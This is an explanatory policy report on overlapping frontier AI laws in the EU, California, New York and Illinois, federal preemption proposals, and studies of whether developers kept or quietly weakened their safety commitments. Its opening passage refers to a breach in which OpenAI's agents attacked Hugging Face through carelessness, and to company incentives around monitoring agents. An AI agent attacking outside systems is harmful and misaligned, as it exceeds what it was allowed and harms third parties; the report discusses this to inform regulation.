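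Deterrence is also more complicated when a breach results from carelessness. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's managers calculated that an attack on Hugging Face would be profitable. A large penalty can still make such a breach less likely if it leads a company to spend more on isolating and monitoring its agents. But if a company is less likely to be penalised for failures it doesn't know about, it has a reason not to examine its logs closely. Lawmakers could counter this by penalising inadequate monitoring itself and reducing penalties for companies that quickly find and report their own failures.

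## When several laws bind the same developer

A developer that offers one model in Europe and the United States has to follow the rules of the EU, California, New York, and Illinois. Much of the work overlaps because New York and Illinois copied much of California's text, but the laws differ in the risks they cover, the officials who receive the documents, and the deadlines. Congress is considering whether the states should keep these powers.

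### A calendar for one model

Suppose an American company with $5 billion in annual revenue trains its first frontier model, using 2 × 10^26 operations. It starts pretraining on 1 October 2026 and releases the model in Europe and the United States on 1 March 2027. It keeps the weights private, uses the model internally, and has signed the whole EU Code of Practice.

| Date | What the company does | Required by | Can the work serve twice? |
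|---|---|---|---|
| By 1 October 2026 | Notifies the Commission that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP | EU | The same compute estimate shows that the company is a frontier developer in the states |
| 1 October 2026 | Publishes a safety framework | California; New York from 1 January 2027 | Yes, one document for both states |
| By 29 October 2026 | Completes the Code's framework, then sends it to the AI Office within five business days | EU | Mostly, with the state framework |
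| Before release | Files ownership details | New York | No |
| Before release | Appoints an EU representative and has outside evaluators test the model | EU | The test results can go into the state transparency reports |
| 1 March 2027 | Sends the AI Office a model report; completes technical documentation and a copyright policy | EU | The model report supplies material for the transparency report |
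| 1 March 2027 | Publishes a transparency report | California, New York, Illinois | Yes, one report for all three |
| 1 March 2027 | Publishes a summary of the training data | EU; California under a separate law | Partly |
| Every three months | Sends summaries of internal-use risk assessments | California, New York | Yes, one text for two offices |
| By 1 September 2027 | Reassesses the model's risks | EU | The findings can inform the state summaries |
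| By 1 October 2027 | Reviews the published framework | California, New York | Yes, and with the Code's review if done together |
| From 1 January 2028 | Publishes a framework and hires a compliance auditor | Illinois | The framework, yes; the audit, no |
| By 1 March 2028 | Reviews the Code's framework and whether staff followed it | EU | Partly, with the Illinois audit |

The table's 2027 start date for the Illinois transparency report is an assumption, based on the fact that legislators postponed only the framework and audit duties. After a safety incident, the developer would also have to file other reports, on different deadlines.

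### Where one document is not enough

The company can base all its frameworks on the Code, which is the most demanding of the four regimes. The Code requires measurable risk tiers and covers dangers such as large-scale manipulation, which the American definition of catastrophic risk omits. If the company also addresses each topic on the states' lists, one text should satisfy all four regimes.

A developer's lawyers may still want two versions of its framework, since a promise in the public Californian version can lead to a lawsuit, while the AI Office reads the Code version in private. The developer might therefore commit to 20 business days of testing in the Code version but only to "appropriate" testing in the Californian one. This is probably lawful if the public version covers the required topics and does not mislead, but Californians would then see a vaguer document than the one the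 developer already has.

The transparency report is easier to reuse. The company can shorten its model report, remove the sensitive details and publish the result in all three states. That public version can also provide most of the summary the Code requires, but the AI Office still needs the full model report.

The requirements for training-data summaries overlap less closely. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) mentions California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish such summaries. The EU has its own template for them, so the company can reuse the information it collects but has to prepare a separate summary for each jurisdiction.

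The Illinois audit is the largest addition. The firm that evaluates the model for the EU could also do the audit, but the company would still need both. An audit at the 5 million dollars assumed earlier would cost 0.1 percent of this company's revenue. For a company that already follows the Code, the other state duties require little more than a web page, a quarterly summary and an ownership form.

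### Recognition of another regime's rules

California's act could remove one duplicate filing. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting if its standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule and meet California's reporting duty that way, without sending the state a separate report. If it breaks the federal rule, it also violates California's law.

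California can let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following federal rules that it designates. This saves paperwork without lowering the standard, but it covers only incident reports. A report to the EU's AI Office would not count because California can designate only federal rules. The United States has no federal reporting rule for frontier developers yet, so California has little to designate.

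A company that signs the EU's Code can rely on it to show that it meets the AI Act's duties until the EU adopts harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Act presumes that a company which follows a harmonised standard complies with the duties the standard covers. Signing the Code does not create that presumption, so the AI Office can still find that a signatory broke the Act. Supervision is more predictable for signatories, because officials will mainly check whether they keep to the Code. The Commission can also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

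According to the Commission's list of August 2025, the companies that signed the whole Code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, were not on the list.

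A company that refuses to sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that signs. Meta has to show the AI Office by other means that it meets all of them, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's and explaining the gaps. xAI has to do this only for its transparency and copyright duties. Both can expect more questions from officials, who would otherwise not know how they comply.

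### Pressure on the states without a statute

The Trump administration prefers one light federal standard to a growing number of state laws. The executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the order also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states with AI laws it considered onerous. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and attorneys general from 22 other states and the District of Columbia also objected to federal preemption.

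Colorado was an early target. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, but Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 before any court had ruled, Broadband Breakfast reports. The federal government therefore never had to prove that it could override the original act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements.

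The White House opposed a Utah bill that resembled California's act. HB 286, by the Republican representative Doug Fiefia, used the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and 500 million dollars in yearly revenue, and required public safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. It also required child protection plans for chatbots that had at least a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a 12 February letter telling the state's Senate majority leader that the White House was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

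The letter had no legal force, and other factors may have contributed to the bill's failure, but a Republican legislature had a political reason to heed it. In June Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, so sponsoring the bill evidently did not ruin his standing with Republican voters. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session.

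On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under that statement, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Courts recognise implied preemption, for instance when a company can't obey state and federal law at the same time. But a policy statement gives only the agency's view, and a court would decide for itself whether a conflict exists. EPIC told the FTC that the agency has no authority to preempt state law.

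The theory seems especially weak against the frontier laws. No federal rule prohibits developers from publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident to a state, so the FTC would struggle to identify a conflict. New York amended its law and Illinois adopted its act after the executive order, which suggests that pressure alone will not stop determined legislatures.

### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

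Congress can displace state law directly, but it has had trouble agreeing to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Obernolte then spent months looking for a Democrat to join a bill that would preempt state law, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan wrote that she took part because of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

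The sponsors' June draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, presented the draft as a way to make the leading state duties nationwide standards. After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors narrowed the preemption in the FRONTIER Act, according to Capitol Releases.

Section 9, in the bill text on Rep. Lori Trahan's website, would bar states from adopting or enforcing any rule that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

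- disclosure about catastrophic risks, including frameworks and test results;
- audits and other outside assessment of how developers handle those risks;
- reporting of safety and security incidents to government.

States could still regulate deployers and users, protect minors, set rules for their own purchases of AI, and apply general laws that do not target AI developers. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue because it relies on general laws. Whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because they fall outside the three areas.

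The word "new" is ambiguous. Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at the California, New York and Illinois acts, which already exist. A state could argue that duties it adopted before the federal law are not new, or that a state duty identical to a federal one adds nothing new, so the state may keep enforcing it. The ban on "enforcing" state rules suggests that the sponsors meant to reach existing laws, but they should make that explicit.

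The clause also applies more broadly than the bill's own duties. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who trains an AI model, and the part on incidents covers "an AI model" of any size. If a company trained a protein-design model with 10^25 operations and someone stole the weights, the bill would not require a report because the model is below its threshold, but it would apparently still prevent a state from requiring one.

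There is also a gap in timing, because Section 9 has no delayed start, while large developers would have up to a year after enactment before their federal framework and audit duties began. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, California might be unable to enforce its framework duty from that day, and no federal duty would replace it until 1 March 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly warns about enacting preemption quickly, before evaluation methods and qualified assessors exist. Congress could avoid the gap by displacing each state duty only when the matching federal duty begins.

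Unlike the June draft, section 9 has no expiry date. It also does not depend on the federal duties remaining in force. If a court struck down the disclosure rules, for example as compelled speech, the states could still be barred from imposing their own.

### The revision of November 2026

On 19 November Trahan released a section-by-section outline that replaces this clause with "floor preemption". The federal bill would override weaker state laws but leave in force those that protect the public more than it does, Broadband Breakfast reports. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting. Companies would have to disclose any recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building new models, and have it audited.

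A floor can be hard to apply because which law is stricter depends on the duty and the developer. The July bill's 72-hour deadline for incident reports is stricter than California's 15 days, so it would override California's deadline. But suppose a frontier developer has $600 million in yearly revenue and has spent $300 million on AI over three years. It is a large developer under California law, but its spending is below the bill's $1 billion threshold. For that company, California's framework duty gives more protection than the federal bill.

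If courts compared the laws provision by provision, California's framework duty could survive while its reporting deadline did not. Courts that compared whole statutes would have to decide whether wider coverage makes up for slower reporting. Federal health privacy rules compare individual provisions and preserve the state ones that protect patients more strictly. Trahan's final text should do the same, or name an official who can settle these questions before companies have to litigate them.

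If section 9 were enacted as introduced and worked as its sponsors intend, the company in the calendar would have two sets of rules to follow on severe risks, one European and one federal. With a federal floor instead, it could have five, because each of the three state laws might survive in part.

The November elections strengthened Trahan's position. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that she may proceed without Obernolte. The party also gained full control of six more state governments, which could pass more laws for Congress to preserve or displace. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Trahan would still need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted.

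Saxena reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. On 1 December, Fiefia discussed preemption in Washington with Alan Butler, EPIC's director, and Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). According to Keith, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive law within a year, and Butler did not expect one. Schruers expected some progress but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

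### Consistency, experiment and a federal minimum

Schruers wants one set of rules that companies can follow in all 50 states. He points to online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal data they could use to do so. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) argues for a uniform standard to prevent a patchwork of state laws. Three similar frontier laws are manageable, but 20 laws with different thresholds and definitions would require legal work, taking up time that could go to safety. Frontier models are the same in every state, so consumers gain little from small differences in reporting forms.

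CCIA's estimate of the savings is much less persuasive. Its chief economist calculated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about 600 billion dollars through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about 561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws generally, so it does not show that reporting duties for a few frontier developers slow adoption. Schruers's concern about small businesses hardly applies to laws with a 500-million-dollar revenue test.

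The states' best argument is that they acted while Congress did not. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", and in June he and 202 other lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said in December. Section 9 would last more than three years unless Congress repealed it.

The record supports the point about speed better than the point about experiment, since New York's amendments brought its law closer to California's. Illinois's annual audits are a real experiment, but the first will not begin until 2028. If Congress overrides the Illinois law now, nobody will learn whether the audits find anything.

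Fiefia accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and this is the best reason for a federal minimum. The federal government can license verifiers nationwide, use classified information about weapons, and order a company to stop using a dangerous model. Butler argues that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts between state and federal duties. A federal law that strong would give states less reason to add to it.

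Companies would still have to make repeated filings under a federal floor. Congress could reduce these by extending the approach California uses for incident reports. States would then have to accept the federal form wherever the state and federal duties were the same, and could ask separately only for what their own laws added.

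## What developers have disclosed and whether they kept their word

No authority has yet announced a ruling on whether a developer met its special duties, so the best evidence comes from researchers who compare companies' promises with what those companies publish. These researchers can't read the reports that companies send privately to the AI Office or to California, so they mostly measure how well companies document their safety work in public.

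### Promises made before the laws

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses outside red-teamers. They checked these against what 16 companies had published by 31 December 2024. The companies met an average of 53.3 percent of the indicators. OpenAI met 25 of the 30, or 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 76.7 percent. Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, came last with 13.3 percent.

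Companies did much better on some commitments than on others. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps them market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. They were also the only two whose red-teaming covered every risk named in the commitments.

Eleven of the 16 companies published nothing that met any of the three indicators on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. The other five companies met at most two indicators each, so the average can't be above 21 percent and the lower figure must be closer.

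Only one of the eight commitments promised public reporting, so a company could score low without breaking its word. A company with excellent security would score zero if it disclosed nothing about it. Some high scores are also too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, many of them because they made no models that generate either.

### Before and after the duties became binding

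A second measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models, from training data to effects on society. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies an average of about 41 points, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The edition appeared in December 2025, four months after the EU's duties began and just before California's law took effect.

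Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made the criteria for several indicators stricter and added companies, including xAI and Midjourney. Every company submitted its own report in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to collect the information on six companies themselves.

But some companies disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, revealed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train its main model, but did not disclose its training compute in 2025. Meta's score fell 29 points between the two editions and Mistral's fell 37, though tougher indicators may explain some of the drop. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about, and compute largely determines which developers have special duties.

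The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a comparison of companies before and after California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, kept 35 indicators from its December 2025 edition and added two. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic received a C+; OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C; Meta a D+; and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies graded in both editions, Meta improved, four did worse, and three kept the same grade.

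Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. All but xAI had also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a durable alternative in place.

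### Changes that companies did not announce

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) is the most detailed study of the frameworks themselves. It collects the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, compares the text before and after twelve revisions by seven of those developers, and traces 710 commitments to see which the companies kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or added. It also checks whether each company's own account of a revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post, disclosed every important change.

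Eight of the revisions came with such an account, and they contained 392 important changes. The accounts left out 118 of these altogether. For another 134, they gave only a general indication, for example that safeguards had become "less prescriptive", without enough detail to show what had changed. On the strict measure, then, the share of changes that readers could not properly identify was

(118 + 134) / 392 = 64 percent

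If a general indication is enough, the share is 30 percent.

Across all twelve revisions, 75 percent of the important changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies failed to identify 70 percent of these changes, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used to give a doubling of the pace as an example, but the company dropped that figure while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

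California's duty to justify material changes has not obviously made revisions clearer. On the strict measure, companies failed to identify 60 percent of the changes in three revisions completed before 1 January 2026, and 67 percent in five completed afterwards. With so few revisions, the difference may be due to chance. One of the later five was by Naver, a South Korean company that California's law may not cover.

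Zhu found no published account of any of xAI's four revisions. The last, between December 2025 and June 2026, made 44 important changes, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. If xAI is a large frontier developer, California law may have required it to justify the changes publicly. But the law does not define a material change, and Zhu does not accuse the company of a violation.

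The study's main weakness is its coding. A Claude model made the first assessment of each commitment, and the author then reviewed a large part of the results. When two other Claude models judged whether a company had announced a change fully, partly or not at all, they agreed with his codes in about three-quarters of cases. No second person coded the documents independently, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the sample. Readers can easily verify the changes of wording, however, because the study publishes the passages.

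A simple legal fix would be to require companies to list every important change and state whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it did not do so for version 3.0, the largest revision. The company's explanation of that version did not identify 58 of 86 important changes on the strict measure.

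### Which disclosures improved, and why

The frameworks' clearest improvement is that they cover more. Meta added 57 commitments in its 2026 revision, and Google DeepMind's framework now deals with manipulation, misaligned models and internal use. But companies still disclose little about their training data and compute, and their risk thresholds are often hard to measure. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that when developers publish their weights, many of their model descriptions warn of harmful output without explaining how the developer tested for it.

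The improvements coincided with the new laws but may have had other causes. Models became much more capable in the same months, which gave companies new dangers to write about. Business customers may have asked for more documentation, and companies may have wanted better grades in the next index. Some companies probably prepared for the laws before they took effect, so comparing conduct before and after that date would underestimate the laws' influence. Researchers have no good comparison group, because almost every leading developer sells in both California and the EU.

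A document's wording can be better evidence of a law's influence than its date. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, whose first version dates from December 2025. In it, the company promises to publish a justification within 30 days of any material update. The promise is worded almost the same as California's law, which is very likely its source. The company also promises a list of changes, which the law does not require, but it has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers can't check whether the list is complete.

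DeepMind's new section on manipulation is weaker evidence. Manipulation is one of the four risks that the EU Code requires developers to assess, but the company could have added the section for scientific reasons. Internal emails or interviews with the staff who wrote the framework might show why it did.

### What the scores can show

The table compares results for the four developers that all three scoring projects assessed.

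| Company | White House indicators met, end of 2024 | Change in transparency score, 2024 to 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | −5 points | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | −14 points | C |
| Google (DeepMind in the last column) | 76.7% | −6 points | C |
| Meta | 66.7% | −29 points | D+ |

OpenAI scores high in the first column and mediocre in the last, partly because the questions differ. A company can more easily show that it does some red-teaming than persuade seven experts that it has a good plan for controlling very advanced AI. IBM met only 53.3 percent of the White House indicators but had the highest transparency score ever recorded, because companies earn points on the transparency index for disclosing many facts about data and energy use that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

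Graders also disagree about the same evidence. In the White House study, two researchers separately scored 480 combinations of company and indicator as yes or no, and they disagreed on 117. They settled these cases in discussion with colleagues. The Future of Life Institute publishes only the average of its experts' grades. An average of 2.0, a C, could mean that all seven gave a C, or that three gave an A, one a C and three an F. Readers can't tell these two cases apart, although the second result deserves much less confidence.

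The choice of indicators can reflect the grader's own views. For example, the AI Safety Index includes indicators for whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025 and whether it took part in the institute's survey. A developer could refuse both and still have excellent safeguards.

A complete document can also describe a poor safeguard. Suppose one company publishes every detail of a weak test with 50 easy questions, while another spends six months on a careful uplift study and publishes only a paragraph about it. The first would score better on many measures of transparency, but the second would know far more about its model. Mistral's failing grade is similarly ambiguous, because the company has signed the EU Code and the AI Office may have a framework that the graders could not read. Mistral's weak results on safety benchmarks are a separate reason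 for concern.

A poor score is not a legal finding either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it is still unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework under California's law. The studies are most useful for finding promises that have disappeared and questions a regulator should ask.

None of them tests whether companies that disclose more have fewer incidents. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that incident reports rose while transparency declined, but this does not show that one caused the other. More people used AI in 2025, and the database covers many kinds of failure that frontier laws do not address.

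A proper test would be difficult because a company that monitors its agents carefully will discover more incidents than one that does not, so good practice can make its record look worse. Researchers would need a consistent definition of an incident and some measure of how much each company used its models. Even then, they would have only a handful of companies to compare. The Gujarat trial of pollution auditors suggests that reliable information can improve conduct, but it did not test whether publishing more documents is enough.

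### Paperwork and the advantage of large companies

Critics argue that these duties mainly produce paperwork, which large companies can afford and their rivals cannot. The Commerce Department estimated that the paperwork for its abandoned reporting rule would take each company about 330 hours a year, or 66,000 dollars at an assumed 200 dollars an hour. That excludes the more expensive work of running uplift studies, hiring outside evaluators and protecting weights. CCIA's estimate of 600 billion dollars in savings from preemption does not measure these costs either.

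If all the duties together cost a developer 20 million dollars a year, that would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns 20 billion, but 4 percent for one that earns 500 million. Large companies therefore have an advantage. Still, 4 percent is a modest expense for most companies that can train a frontier model, and California exempts developers with annual revenue below 500 million from its framework duty. The criticism applies more strongly to the EU's law, which has no revenue test.

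Good documentation does not seem to depend on a company's wealth. The three highest scorers in the transparency index were IBM and two much smaller companies, Writer and AI21 Labs. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. xAI came joint last, although it has raised enough money to build some of the world's largest data centres. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how highly a company prioritises transparency.

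This evidence is limited because describing a model costs less than testing it for dangerous abilities. AI21 Labs' 2024 model used less than a tenth of the compute that puts a model in the EU's upper tier. In the White House study, which covered more safety work, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4 percent and the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent. Differences in business seem to explain this gap better than differences in wealth. The ten included Apple and Nvidia, which could easily have paid for more safety work, and some of the ten mostly use other companies' models, so several commitments did not suit them.

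The complaint that the duties produce documents without changing conduct is harder to answer. Companies published longer frameworks while weakening their pledges to pause. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Supporters can reply that published documents make such suspicions possible, as in the Midas Project's complaint. But unresolved accusations do little to improve safety, so this reply depends on regulators following up.

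### Whether the laws only formalise existing practice

California's legislators accepted part of the second criticism in a finding much like New York's, describing the publication of frameworks as an existing "industry best practice" among major developers. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset for testing whether AI systems follow rules, reproduces the passage. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while the strictest failed.

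The White House study suggests that companies' practices were too uneven for the laws to be a formality. Only two of 16 companies could show that they had given the government non-public information, so a duty to do so was new for most of the industry. However, the frontier laws don't cover some of those companies, because the companies are too small or their models too modest. The laws changed less in the daily work of OpenAI and Anthropic, which already ran outside tests and published frameworks. For them, the laws mainly added deadlines, official recipients and penalties.

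Supporters also argue that a company can abandon a voluntary practice whenever it becomes inconvenient, and the falling transparency scores and weakened pledges support this argument. But the American state laws require companies to have a framework while letting them decide how much to promise in it, so the laws do little to stop companies from weakening their commitments.
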